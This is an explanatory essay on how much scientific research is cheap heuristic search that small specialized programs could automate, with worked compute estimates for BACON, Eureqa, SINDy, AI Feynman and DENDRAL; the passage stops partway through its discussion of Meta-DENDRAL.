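# How Much of Scientific Research Is Cheap Search That Small Specialized Systems Can Automate

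## What does it mean to call research cheap search?

Computational scientific discovery is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that develops programs to do parts of scientific research, such as finding a law in a table of measurements, inferring the structure of a molecule, or choosing the next experiment. Work on it began in the 1960s, on computers much weaker than a present-day phone. *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery* (Langley, 2024) reports that by 2000 such programs had contributed to numerous findings published in refereed journals. Several of the early programs used very little computation. If much of research resembles the work they did, small programs built for one purpose could take over a large share of it, and forecasters who tie the automation of science to ever larger AI models are focusing on the wrong constraint. If it doesn't, the early programs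 succeeded because their problems were unusually easy to automate.

Most programs in the field treat discovery as a search through possible answers. The programmer supplies a starting point and operators, which are moves that turn one candidate answer into another. Together these determine the search space, which is the set of all candidates the program can construct. The programmer doesn't have to list them, and usually couldn't. An evaluator scores or rejects each candidate, for example by its fit to data or by a laboratory test. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, steer the program towards promising candidates so that it can leave most of the space unexamined, and a stopping rule determines when the search ends.

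In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who was one of the founders of AI, recalls an example from his own work. About half of the different words in a book occur exactly once, about a sixth occur twice and about a twelfth occur three times. In 1954 Simon found by hand a formula that gives these fractions. If i is the number of occurrences, the formula is 1/(i(i + 1)), which equals 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 when i is 1, 2 and 3. A program could build this formula from i in three steps by adding one, multiplying by i and taking the reciprocal. These steps are a reconstruction and may not be the ones Simon took. The program would use the word counts as its evaluator, and it would also have to try many wrong steps. With ten operators available at every step, there are a thousand sequences of three steps and ten billion sequences of ten. A heuristic that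 leaves only three operators worth trying at each step cuts the ten billion to 59,049.

### Is there a logic of discovery?

For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers of science would have thought this project misconceived. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper (1959) distinguished sharply between inventing a theory and testing it. Scientists test a theory logically, by deducing predictions from it, comparing them with experiment, and rejecting the theory if the predictions fail. But Popper thought there was "no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas", and that how a theory occurs to someone is a matter for psychology, like the origin of a musical theme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* attributes a similar view to William Whewell, who argued in 1840 that every discovery begins with a "happy thought" and that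 no rule can produce one.

Simon took the other side in 1966, and in 1973 he published *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* He proposed that a scientist looking for a law uses heuristic search, as a chess player does when choosing a move or a physician when making a diagnosis, so science needs no separate theory of discovery. In his view, insight is recognition, in which a trained mind notices a familiar cue or something unexpected.

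Simon's work on word counts shows what he had in mind. The formula 1/(i(i + 1)) is also a ratio of factorials, (i − 1)!/(i + 1)!, and Simon vaguely remembered seeing similar ratios in a printed table of integrals. He searched the table and found the Beta function, a standard tool in probability. That suggested a random process behind the numbers, and he then modeled a text that grows word by word, in which the flow of words into each frequency class balances the flow out. None of these steps looks like magic, but they relied on a good deal of mathematics that Simon already knew.

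The two views disagree less than their slogans suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a narrow sense of "logic", formal rules that mechanically derive new ideas from data, from a broad one, any reasoned procedure that can be laid out step by step. Philosophers who defend a logic of discovery mostly concede that there isn't one in the narrow sense, since heuristics guarantee nothing. Bruce Buchanan, a philosopher by training who helped build DENDRAL, an early program for inferring molecular structures, accordingly replaced the goal of producing true hypotheses with that of finding efficient rules for picking out the reasonable candidates from a suitable set (quoted in Darden 1997, *Recent Work in Computational Scientific Discovery*). This is consistent with Popper's narrow claim. The broader claim that invention lies beyond rational analysis altogether is more doubtful,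 and programs can supply evidence on it. A program that starts from what the discoverer knew and reaches the same result shows at least one set of steps that suffices.

Simon (1995), in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, sorted the evidence into four kinds: detailed histories of particular discoveries, programs that repeat old discoveries, people who repeat them in the psychologist's laboratory, and programs that make new ones. Simon called new discoveries by programs "all too rare". The laboratory evidence is perhaps more telling. Experimenters gave fourteen college students the numbers behind Kepler's third law, which ties a planet's year to its distance from the Sun, without telling them what the numbers were. Four students found the law. That is a high rate for such a famous discovery, and it favours Simon's view that the step from data to law is ordinary. But it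 also suggests that much of the difficulty lay earlier, in knowing to look at periods and distances and getting clean figures for them.

Simon's answer to this was that scientists search in several spaces at once: for hypotheses, but also for observations, instruments, problems and ways of representing a problem. Schunn and Klahr (1995), in *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*, observed something similar. More than a hundred undergraduates ran experiments on a simulated milk truck to work out what a mystery command did to its delivery route. Early on they described results one step at a time, such as the third step moving to fourth place and the fourth to fifth. Later they described whole segments, such as the last five steps now running in order of house number, and the command's effect can be stated briefly in those terms. Schunn and Klahr call this change a search in a space of data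 representations, where a representation is the variables, concepts and notation used to state a problem and its possible answers.

This is persuasive as a description of students but incomplete as a recipe for a program. A search needs operators, and Schunn and Klahr acknowledge that nobody knows of a universal generator of representations. Their model includes heuristics for picking one from an existing stock. "Discovery is search" is close to a plain description of what many programs do when people have already fixed the space, but the idea that scientists also find the space itself by searching was still a research programme in 1995, and critics of the search view have concentrated on that gap. Downes, in *Herbert Simon’s Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, also doubts that a model of one mind can account for discoveries made by several people working together.

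### How cheap is cheap?

As a convenient threshold, a search counts as cheap here if it takes at most 10^18 arithmetic operations. A current workstation can do 10^12 operations a second, so it can finish such a search within a million seconds, or just under 12 days.

Large AI models are far above the line. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks computing trends, finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run in an Epoch AI summary, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 500 million times the yardstick, and would take the same workstation about 16 million years. A line ten times higher or lower would still separate a workstation from a data centre.

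Suppose that the formula search takes 100 operations to check one formula against the data. Checking all ten billion ten-step formulas then takes one second. Sixteen steps use up the whole budget, and a seventeenth would stretch the run from 12 days to nearly four months. A machine ten times faster could search only one more step in the same time. The heuristic that keeps three operators out of ten cuts the sixteen-step search to 43 million formulas, which take a few thousandths of a second to check. Better heuristics, which come from knowing something about the field, can therefore replace much of the computation that a search seems to need.

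The count has to include the training of any model a search relies on. Otherwise, every large neural network would look cheap once someone else had paid to train it.

Whether a search is cheap also depends on when it is run, because the price of computation has fallen so much. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that computer performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since the days of manual calculation. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimates that the computation a dollar buys has grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s on one measure, and every 7.7 years on another. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that costs are still falling fast this century, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

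A machine of about 1970 that did a million operations a second would complete 2.6 × 10^12 of them in a month. Today's workstation does that in under three seconds. The 10^18 operations that now take 12 days would have taken the 1970 machine more than 30,000 years. So a search that is cheap now may not have been cheap, or even possible, when somebody first thought of it. If a program did some part of research on 1970 hardware, and people still do that part by hand, a shortage of computation can't be the reason. If the search only became feasible in 2010, hardware was probably the obstacle, and more hardware may make further searches feasible.

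### Computation, experiment and set-up

Computation is only one of the resources a search can require. A program that proposes a million compounds and scores each with a thousand operations performs 10^9 operations, which would take a thousandth of a second on the workstation and about 17 minutes on the 1970 machine. A laboratory that tests one compound a day would need about 2,700 years to test them all.

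A good score lets the chemist test only the hundred best candidates and finish in a little over three months. But the time saved depends on how well the score agrees with laboratory results, and checking that also takes experiments. Langley points out that data are scarce and expensive to collect in most sciences. Computation has become far cheaper since 1970, but a yeast culture still takes about as long to grow.

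The example leaves out a third cost, the set-up work. Before the program ran, somebody decided which property was worth looking for, which compounds should count as candidates, how to describe them to a computer and what the score should measure. That might take an afternoon or ten years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists the same tasks for present-day predictive models, where people define the problem, fix the form of the inputs and outputs, select the training data and choose the measure of success. A count of arithmetic operations includes none of this work. A search can therefore be cheap by that measure even when the discovery as a whole took a great deal of work, and a low count is weak evidence that a machine did most of it.

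### The parts of research

Some parts of research may well be cheap search while others are not. Langley distinguishes eight abilities. The first six are forming taxonomies, finding qualitative laws, finding numeric laws, and building structural, causal and process models. Langley describes each of these as a search and names programs that have done it. The other two are experimenting and observing, and measuring and identifying variables. Langley acknowledges leaving out problem formulation, which comes first in Simon's 1987 list of what scientists do. The working list below merges some of Langley's items and adds three: choosing a question, interpreting results and revising concepts.

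| Part of research | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Decides what is worth finding out and looks answerable | Simon in 1935, asking how city officials split a budget when they cannot compare its uses |
| Forming categories | Sorts things into kinds | Grouping stars by their infrared spectra |
| Finding laws | States a regularity, in words or numbers | Acids react with alkalis to form salts |
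| Inferring hidden structures | Works out the unseen parts of a thing | Quarks as components of known particles |
| Building causal and process models | Says what brings about what, and in what order | A food web that connects 45 species |
| Designing and running experiments | Picks what to vary and measure, then does it | Knocking out a yeast gene and watching the yeast grow |
| Interpreting results | Decides what a measurement means for the hypotheses | Hans Krebs, struck by how much urea appeared after a little ornithine went in |
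| Revising concepts | Changes the terms in which everyone states the problem | Giving up phlogiston for oxygen |

A specialized system does one of these parts, usually for one kind of problem. A program that fits formulas to measurements, for example, cannot infer a molecule. King writes that most AI systems in science still automate a single task, and that integration is the unsolved problem. The parts depend on one another. A program that looks for qualitative laws has to be given the categories, and one that looks for equations often has to be told which quantities are related. People translate the output of one program into the input of the next. A general model (a large model trained on broad data that people can use for many kinds of task without rebuilding it) might do that translation, which a collection of specialized systems will not do on its own.

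The forecast "AI does most research" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean most of the tasks, the working hours or the results. If programs take over six of a laboratory's eight tasks, and those six used to fill ten hours of a forty-hour week, AI does most of the tasks but only a quarter of the work measured in hours. Counting results can make AI's share look larger. King notes that the public database of structures predicted by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, covers more than 200 million proteins, far more than biologists have ever determined by experiment. Measured by the number of structures, machines already do nearly all of that branch of biology, although biologists still have plenty of work to do.

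## Can a program find laws in measurements with little computation?

Langley notes that the search for numeric laws has always been the most active branch of computational scientific discovery. The best-known early program in this branch, BACON, needed almost no computation. Langley began work on it in the 1970s and developed it with Simon and others. BACON takes a table of measurements and looks for a combination of the measured quantities that stays constant.

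*Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) describes the three rules at the core of BACON. If two quantities rise together, BACON computes their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. If a quantity has nearly the same value in every row, BACON proposes that it always has that value. BACON adds each new ratio or product to the table as a column and applies the same rules to it.

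Finding Kepler's third law takes three steps. In the table below, D is a planet's distance from the Sun in multiples of Earth's distance, and P is the length of its year in Earth years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

D and P rise together, so the first rule produces D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the second rule multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. The new column rises as D/P falls, so the second rule applies again and gives D²/P × D/P, or D³/P². Its values are nearly the same for all three planets, so the third rule proposes a law. *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) reports the same sequence for six planets.

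BACON examined three candidates on this path. Trying every pair of columns at each stage would have added three more, two of them duplicates of columns already in the table. Calculating the three candidates for three planets takes nine multiplications and divisions. Even if matching the rules to the data took ten thousand times as much computation as the arithmetic, the machine of 1970 would have finished in a tenth of a second.

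BACON's heuristics saved little computation here, though. If the exponents of D and P can each run from −3 to 3, there are only 48 combinations to try, and half of them are reciprocals of the other half. A program without heuristics would have found the law just as easily. People may well search in a similar way to BACON. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports that four of fourteen students found this law in unlabelled numbers, using heuristics that resembled BACON's, and that a fifth came very close.

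The rules matter more when there are more variables, and BACON then also needs experiments. It varies one quantity while holding the others fixed, finds a law, and treats the constants in that law as data for the next round. For a gas, it first finds that pressure times volume is constant at a fixed temperature and amount of gas. It then varies the temperature and finds that PV/T is constant, and finally varies the amount and arrives at the ideal gas law. The arithmetic is trivial at each level, but BACON needs a measurement for every combination of settings. With three values for each quantity it varies, the gas takes 27 measurements. Black's law, which predicts the final temperature when two substances mix, involves two masses, two starting temperatures and two choices of substance, so it would take 729. BACON keeps computation low partly by requiring a lot of laboratory work. Such experiments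 aren't always possible, since astronomers, for example, cannot hold a planet's distance fixed while they change the length of its year.

### Genetic search, sparse regression and decomposition

Later programs dropped the requirement to vary one thing at a time. Most of them do symbolic regression, which searches for the form of an equation as well as for the numbers in it. (Ordinary regression takes the form as given and only fits the numbers.)

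Eureqa, by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson, uses genetic search, a method modeled on biological evolution. It starts with random formulas, changes and recombines their parts, keeps the ones that fit the data better, and repeats. Schmidt and Lipson's *Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009) gives the example of an ellipse, where the search starts with x + x − c − y, which fits badly, and reaches the right form, y·y + c·x·x, after thirteen changes.

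The main difficulty was designing the evaluator. Schmidt and Lipson wanted to find conserved quantities such as energy, but infinitely many useless formulas are also constant. For example, sin²x + cos²x equals 1 for every x. In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), they therefore score a formula by whether it predicts how fast one measured quantity changes relative to another. In *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"* (2012), Hillar and Sommer dispute the claim that this score assumes nothing about physics.

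Schmidt and Lipson filmed swinging pendulums and sliding carts and gave the motion data to a program called Eureqa. Eureqa ran on 32 processor cores and found the energy law of a cart on springs in a few minutes. It took 30 hours for a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another and the motion can be chaotic. That is 960 core-hours, or about 3.5 × 10^16 operations if each core performs 10^10 operations a second, a generous figure for 2009. This is 3.5 per cent of the threshold for cheap search, and the workstation from the previous section would need just under ten hours to do it.

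Eureqa searched a much larger space, which Schmidt and Lipson put at roughly 10^108 equations. If checking one formula takes a thousand operations, the double-pendulum run checked at most 3.5 × 10^13 of them. It succeeded because good formulas tend to descend from partly good ones, so the search could find them by building on formulas that scored well. When Schmidt and Lipson started the search with scrambled terms from the laws of simpler systems, the time fell from 30–40 hours to seven or eight.

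Eureqa returns about ten equations of different lengths, and Schmidt and Lipson still picked the final one by hand, usually at the point where a little extra length greatly improved accuracy.

SINDy (2016) avoids most of the search. The user supplies a library of possible terms, and the program works out which of them belong in an equation for how a system changes. For populations of hares x and lynxes y, the library might be 1, x, y, x², xy and y². The program estimates the growth rate of x from the data and fits it with a weighted sum of these six terms. It uses sparse regression, which forces most of the weights to zero, whereas ordinary regression would give every term some weight. The result might be ax − bxy, where ax is the growth from hares breeding and bxy is the loss from lynxes eating them. According to *Automated Scientific Discovery* (Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023), a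 1990s program called Lagrange already worked this way with ordinary regression.

This takes very little computation when the library is small. Three variables and their products up to the fifth power give 56 terms. Fitting 56 weights to 10,000 time points takes about 10,000 × 56², or 3 × 10^7, operations. Ten rounds of fitting and discarding terms would take the workstation well under a thousandth of a second. But SINDy can only build equations from the terms in its library. If the true equation contains sin(3.7x) and the library has only powers of x, SINDy can at best find an approximation.

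A third approach is to break the problem into smaller ones. *AI Feynman* (2019), by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, describes a program that looks for properties that many physics formulas share. For instance, the units on both sides of an equation must match, which rules out most combinations. A force may also depend only on the difference between two positions. To test this, the program trains a small neural network to fit the data and checks whether the network's output stays the same when both positions shift by the same amount. If it does, the program can replace the two positions with their difference. The program also checks whether a formula separates into parts that have no variables in common.

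Finding one of the ten billion ten-step formulas from the previous section takes 50,000 times less work if it splits into two five-step parts, because each part requires a search of only 100,000 candidates. Udrescu and Tegmark tested the program on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, with a limit of two hours of processor time for each. It recovered all 100, and Eureqa recovered 71 under the same limit. Two hours on one core at the rate assumed for Eureqa is 7 × 10^13 operations, so all 100 equations fit within 10^16 operations. The program had plenty of data, as *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) points out, but in most sciences data are scarcer than computation.

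### Where the search stops being cheap

All of these results concern short formulas with few variables. The next table shows how many formulas use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The count includes duplicates such as x + y and y + x, which a well-designed program would skip.

| Operations in the formula | Formulas with 2 variables | Formulas with 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
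| 3 | 5,120 | 3.2 million |
| 5 | 2.8 million | 43 billion |
| 8 | 4.8 × 10^10 | 9.4 × 10^16 |
| 12 | 2.9 × 10^16 | 3.5 × 10^25 |

If checking a formula takes 100 operations, a search within this report's limit of 10^18 operations can test 10^16 formulas. That is enough to test every formula with up to eleven mathematical operations when there are two variables, but only up to seven when there are ten. Heuristics can reach more complex formulas, but they also have limits, and Schmidt and Lipson expect Eureqa's running time to grow exponentially with the law's complexity in the worst case. SINDy's library of candidate terms also grows with the number of variables. With polynomial terms up to degree five, it has 3,003 terms for ten variables, which is still easy to fit, but almost 97 million for a hundred. A single fit to 10,000 time points would then take about 10^20 operations, which exceeds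 the limit. Kramer and colleagues list the restriction to a very small number of variables among the field's open problems.

Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, prove that no method can find the best formula efficiently in every case unless P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently. "Efficiently" here means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

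The proof uses formulas that can only add variables together. If the data consist of a single row with x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9 and x₃ = 20, then x₁ + x₂ + x₂ + x₃ exactly fits a target of 44, but no formula fits a target of 43. Deciding whether any such sum equals the target is the unbounded subset sum problem, which is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently. An efficient method for finding the best formula would also solve this problem efficiently. Virgolin and Pissis show that the result still holds when formulas may contain constants.

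This matters less for physics because the subset sum problem is only hard when the numbers have a great many digits. For small targets, a computer can work upwards from zero and note which totals it can reach. Measurements rarely have more than a few reliable digits, and a law doesn't have to fit them perfectly. The theorem rules out a method that is efficient in every case, but finding a law for the double pendulum didn't require one.

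*Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a second proof, arguing that the sums of variables used in the first are too simple to represent real formulas. It represents all possible formulas as paths through a network and compares the search for a formula with a hard problem about finding trees in networks. The proof looks incomplete because it shows how to restate a formula search as a tree problem, but proving hardness requires a way to turn any instance of the tree problem into a formula search. The paper asserts that step without constructing it for an arbitrary network. The first proof is still enough to show hardness, since a general method would have to handle the simple formulas too.

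Noise is a more practical obstacle. Eureqa needed about ten times as much computation for filmed data from the double pendulum as for simulated data without noise. Langley's *BACON*, the first report on the program of that name, lists the inability to handle noise among the program's limitations. Later versions of the program treated values within a set margin as constant. Somebody has to choose that margin, and the program misses real laws if the margin is too tight and accepts false ones if it is too loose.

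The philosopher Albrecht Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, examined the data behind BACON's successes. The first version found Kepler's law in data for three invented planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, which fit the law exactly. The third version used more realistic figures and needed a margin wide enough to accept 0.986 as equal to 0.971. The six-planet table of 1981 also looks rather clean, since D³/P² agrees to four figures for five of the six planets.

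Heeffer's best example comes from optics. In the second century Ptolemy published a table of how light bends as it passes from air into water. For angles of incidence from 10 to 80 degrees in steps of 10, the angles of refraction are 8, 15.5, 22.5, 29, 35, 40.5, 45.5 and 50 degrees. Each increase is half a degree smaller than the one before. A quadratic formula, 0.825i − 0.0025i² for an angle i, fits the table exactly, while the correct law, which uses sines, gives about 48 degrees instead of 50 in the last row. According to Heeffer, ancient astronomers customarily built tables from steadily shrinking steps, so Ptolemy's numbers were partly calculated. A program that scores formulas by their fit would choose the wrong law here, even with more computation.

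Hidden variables cause a different kind of failure, because the right formula isn't in the search space. D³/P² is constant for planets of the same star, but its value is proportional to the star's mass. If a table mixes planets from several stars and has no column for mass, no combination of D and P is constant across it. BACON can sometimes solve this by assigning a number to each named object, which is how it arrived at specific heats, but the table must record which star each planet belongs to. Eureqa's results also depended on which variables its data included. From a pendulum's positions alone, it found the equation of a circle, which is true but doesn't describe the pendulum's energy. It found the energy law once it also had velocities.

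The choice of examples also matters. When Schmidt and Lipson supplied only data from fast, chaotic swings of the double pendulum, Eureqa found conservation of angular momentum, which is nearly correct at high speed because gravity has little effect there. It found the exact energy law after they added slow swings. In all these cases people decided what to measure. The later section on set-up work discusses the complaint that BACON was given the right variables.

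### Testing programs on laws they may already know

In 2021 William La Cava and colleagues proposed SRBench, a benchmark for comparing symbolic regression programs. Virgolin and Pissis report that it covers more than 20 algorithms and more than 250 data sets, and that several of the best performers use genetic search. In 2022 the program Operon was the most accurate, and GP-GOMEA, which Virgolin helped to develop, was best at finding short formulas with decent accuracy. Both build on the kind of search that Eureqa uses, and neither depends on a large pretrained model.

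More recent systems use large language models. Typically, the model proposes formulas, an ordinary program fits their constants and scores them, and the model uses the scores to try again. One such system, LLM-Feynman, rediscovered more than 90 per cent of the Feynman equations. This result is less impressive given that AI Feynman had already recovered all 100 equations in its test with a couple of processor hours for each, and that language models are trained on physics textbooks. Kramer and colleagues warn that the standard benchmarks are part of the models' training data, and that nobody has adequately studied how much this affects the scores. These systems also require a lot of computation if the model's training is counted.

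*PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark designed to separate discovery from recall. It contains 97 simulated physics problems from six areas. The program under test chooses values for the variables, receives the outcome, and must work out the equation within a limited number of experiments. It scores only if its equation is equivalent to the true one.

PhysGym is useful because it presents each problem in several versions. At the first level, the program gets a full description of the situation and could in principle derive the answer without experimenting. The second level removes the description but still explains each variable, and the third leaves only the variables' names. The fourth replaces even the names, so mass and velocity become var_1 and var_2. A model that does well at the first level and badly at the fourth was relying on what it knew about physics. Physicists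 rely on such knowledge too, but a score that depends on it is a poor guide to performance on a law that no textbook contains. The fourth level is close to the task that the students faced with Kepler's unlabelled numbers, and to BACON's usual working conditions.

### How many of the laws were new?

The best-known demonstrations found no new laws. BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law, Ohm's law, Archimedes' principle, the law of refraction, Black's law and much of nineteenth-century chemistry. Eureqa found energy laws that physicists could have written down two centuries earlier, and all of AI Feynman's equations came from Feynman's physics lectures. Testing on known laws is useful because the tester can tell whether the answer is right. But somebody has already found suitable variables and clean enough data for a known law, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a program would do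 on problems where that work remains undone.

Researchers have since used symbolic regression in astrophysics, chemistry, medicine, economics and other fields, and Langley mentions systems that worked on novel data. An article in Communications of the ACM describes a successor project to Eureqa that studied how yeast cells break down sugar. The program started with about 1,000 random equations and focused on the conditions under which their predictions differed most, since an experiment there would eliminate the most candidates. It ended with the set of equations that best fit the data. Lipson said that an expert still has to consider what the equations mean and decide whether they are useful. In the same article, the physicist Elihu Abrahams, who together with Philip Anderson had argued in 2009 that machines had no way to establish new physical law, said that nothing since then had changed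 his mind.

Most scientists produce results much closer to a useful equation for one metabolic pathway than to a new law of physics. New laws are probably scarce more because suitable data are rare than because the search is hard. Simon compared the problem to a recipe for rabbit stew, which begins with catching the rabbit. Before anyone can find a formula, they need data that look as though a smooth formula could have produced them. Simon thought such data were much rarer in biology and the social sciences than in physics. He had come across them only once in his fifty-year career, in the counts of words, species and city sizes.

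The developers of BACON guessed that scientists spend between 1 and 10 per cent of their time finding laws in data, though they said they had no figures to base this on. Heeffer, who quotes the passage, thinks even 1 per cent is very high. If the guess is right, a program that did this work instantly would save a scientist at most four hours of a forty-hour week.

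## Can a program find explanations in a field whose knowledge is written down?

A formula such as Kepler's third law summarizes measurements without explaining them. Scientists often want to know what unseen cause produced an observation, such as which molecule produced a set of instrument readings. Philosophers use the term abduction for inferring a hypothesis that would explain an observation. Abduction is uncertain because several hypotheses may explain the same observation. But if people have written down which causes produce which effects, a program can list the possible causes, work out what each would produce, and reject those that don't match the observation.

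DENDRAL, which began at Stanford University in 1965, worked this way. In *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) call it the first application of AI to a problem of scientific reasoning. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started the project, and Buchanan and the chemist Carl Djerassi soon joined them. Lederberg hoped to identify unknown compounds on Mars from a spacecraft instrument's readings. An ordinary research computer could run the program on Earth, but computation was the obstacle on Mars because NASA froze the design of the Viking mission by 1970, before any computer fit for space travel was powerful enough.

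### From a spectrum to a structure

A chemist often knows which atoms a molecule contains but not how they connect. A mass spectrometer gives clues by bombarding a sample with electrons, which break many of the molecules into charged fragments. It records the fragments' masses and how common each mass is. The chemist then has to work backwards from this record, called a mass spectrum, to a molecule that would break in that way.

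DENDRAL took a molecular formula and a mass spectrum. A companion program could often work out the molecule's total mass from the spectrum alone. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Organic Chemistry* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1980) describes tests in which the companion program's five best guesses included the right mass for 257 of 265 compounds. DENDRAL then worked in three stages, which its developers called planning, generating and testing.

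Suppose, for example, that the formula is C₆H₁₂O, which has a mass of 100, and the spectrum has strong peaks at 57 and 71 and a smaller one at 72. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) gives rules for ketones, which are molecules with a carbon–oxygen (CO) group between two carbon chains. They tend to break right next to the CO group, on either side.

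The planner checks the spectrum for signs of particular groups of atoms. The CO group has a mass of 28, so a peak at 57 fits a CO group with a two-carbon chain (mass 29), and a peak at 71 fits a CO group with a three-carbon chain (mass 43). The planner therefore adds this arrangement to a list of required parts, and it keeps another list of parts that the spectrum rules out.

The generator then builds every molecule that satisfies both lists. Six ketones have the formula C₆H₁₂O, but only two have a two-carbon group on one side and a three-carbon group on the other. The three-carbon group is straight in one and branched in the other.

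The tester predicts a spectrum for each candidate. Under another of the chemists' rules, a chain that extends at least three carbons in a row from the CO group can lose its outer part while a hydrogen atom moves from that part to the rest of the molecule. In the straight-chain molecule, this leaves a fragment of mass 72. The branched chain is too short for this to happen. Because the measured spectrum has a peak at 72, DENDRAL would rank the straight-chain molecule first.

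### How many molecules are there?

The search space grows quickly with the size of the molecule. The simplest case is the alkanes, which contain only carbon and hydrogen and have no rings or double bonds.

| Alkane | Possible structures |
|---|---|
| C₅H₁₂ | 3 |
| C₁₀H₂₂ | 75 |
| C₂₀H₄₂ | 366,319 |
| C₃₀H₆₂ | 4.1 billion |
| C₄₀H₈₂ | 6.2 × 10¹³ |

If building and testing one structure takes 10,000 operations, the 1970 machine could have processed all the 20-carbon alkanes in about an hour, but the 30-carbon alkanes would have taken 16 months. A current workstation would take 41 seconds for the 30-carbon alkanes and about a week for the 40-carbon ones. Allowing oxygen, nitrogen or rings adds many more possible structures.

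The generator had to list every structure exactly once. Lederberg had worked out how to give each ring-free molecule a unique name, and the program could use these names to avoid repeats. Molecules with rings were much harder, because the same symmetrical molecule can be represented in many ways, but the team eventually proved that its method for them was also complete and free of duplicates. In a foreword to the 1980 book, Djerassi explains that completeness matters to chemists identifying a molecule because they have to be able to claim that they considered every structure that fits the evidence. Chemists planning how to make a molecule needn't think of every possible route.

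Chemical knowledge kept the lists short. In one demonstration, the chemist gave CONGEN, DENDRAL's generator for molecules with rings, the formula C₁₂H₁₄O and nine other facts, such as that the molecule had no methyl groups and that its CO group sat in a ring of five carbons. CONGEN treated each known fragment as a single atom and found 18 ways to put them together. Expanding the fragments into ordinary atoms gave 47 complete structures.

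DENDRAL's developers also tried to improve a candidate structure step by step, much as Eureqa improves formulas. They had little success because a very small change to a molecule can completely change how it breaks apart, so a nearly correct structure may have a spectrum that looks nothing like the right one. Since DENDRAL couldn't reach the answer by improving partly good candidates, it had to rule out large numbers of possible structures in advance.

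### Did it match chemists?

The first large version of DENDRAL ran on a computer in Santa Monica. The team used it from Palo Alto over the telephone, and monthly phone bills of $2,000 were common. The program then moved to a PDP-6 at Stanford, where it ran in 16K words (about 74 kilobytes) of memory.

In 1969 Buchanan and colleagues reported a contest on three problems between the program, some graduate students and a postdoctoral fellow. On the second problem the program found the right structure. One student narrowed the answer to two structures and another to four, with the right one in both sets, and the postdoctoral fellow missed it. On the third problem the program was wrong, while the postdoctoral fellow named two structures as equally likely, one of them correct. The chemists took 15 to 40 minutes per problem, and the program took two to five. At a million operations a second, five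 minutes is 3 × 10⁸ operations, which a current workstation would finish in less than a thousandth of a second.

King credits DENDRAL with expert-level performance. Lindsay and colleagues say only that it rivalled non-expert chemists on the classes of compounds for which it had rules. Three problems are too few to settle which claim is right, but the second fits them better. The early classes were amino acids, ketones, ethers, alcohols, amines and two families of sulfur compounds, and steroids came later. Assuming that every bond breaks, one at a time, was enough for amino acids but failed on the other classes, so most of those needed their own rules.

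The program had a clearer advantage where the work was tedious. It could identify the compounds in an unseparated mixture of estrogens, which involves too much cross-checking for a person to do thoroughly by hand. A later program, MECHEM, had the same advantage in searching systematically for the series of steps by which a chemical reaction takes place. Darden reports that it found pathways chemists had missed. People tend to settle on one hypothesis before looking at the alternatives.

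An exhaustive search doesn't always change the answer, though. DENDRAL's developers gave the program the evidence from about a dozen published papers, and it often found other structures that fitted. Later experiments showed that the chemists had been right in every case but one. They may have used knowledge that they hadn't put in their papers, which is a problem for any program that relies on what people write down.

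DENDRAL was also useful only for problems of moderate difficulty. Lindsay and colleagues put the useful range at roughly a dozen to a hundred candidates, which they call a rather small window. If the program returned only a few candidates, the chemist could probably have managed without it, and if it returned a thousand, the problem was still practically unsolved.

### Learning the rules from examples

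Meta-DENDRAL was an attempt to get the rules without asking a chemist for them. People gave it the known structures and spectra of molecules in one class, and it looked for rules about how molecules in that class break.

The program first listed the breaks that could have produced each peak, then searched for what those breaks had in common. It started from a very general rule, such as "any bond may break", and added conditions one at a time, such as "the bond must be next to a nitrogen atom". It kept a condition if it made the rule fit the data better. Finally, it merged overlapping rules and narrowed or dropped those that predicted peaks the spectra didn't contain. This is also heuristic search, but the candidates are rules instead of molecules.

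The team first tried the program on classes of compounds that chemists already understood. From the spectra of 11 simple amines, it produced five rules, all known to chemists, that accounted for 84 per cent of the signal. From the spectra of ten estrogens, it produced eight rules. Five matched rules in the chemical literature that nobody had given the program, and the other three were plausible.

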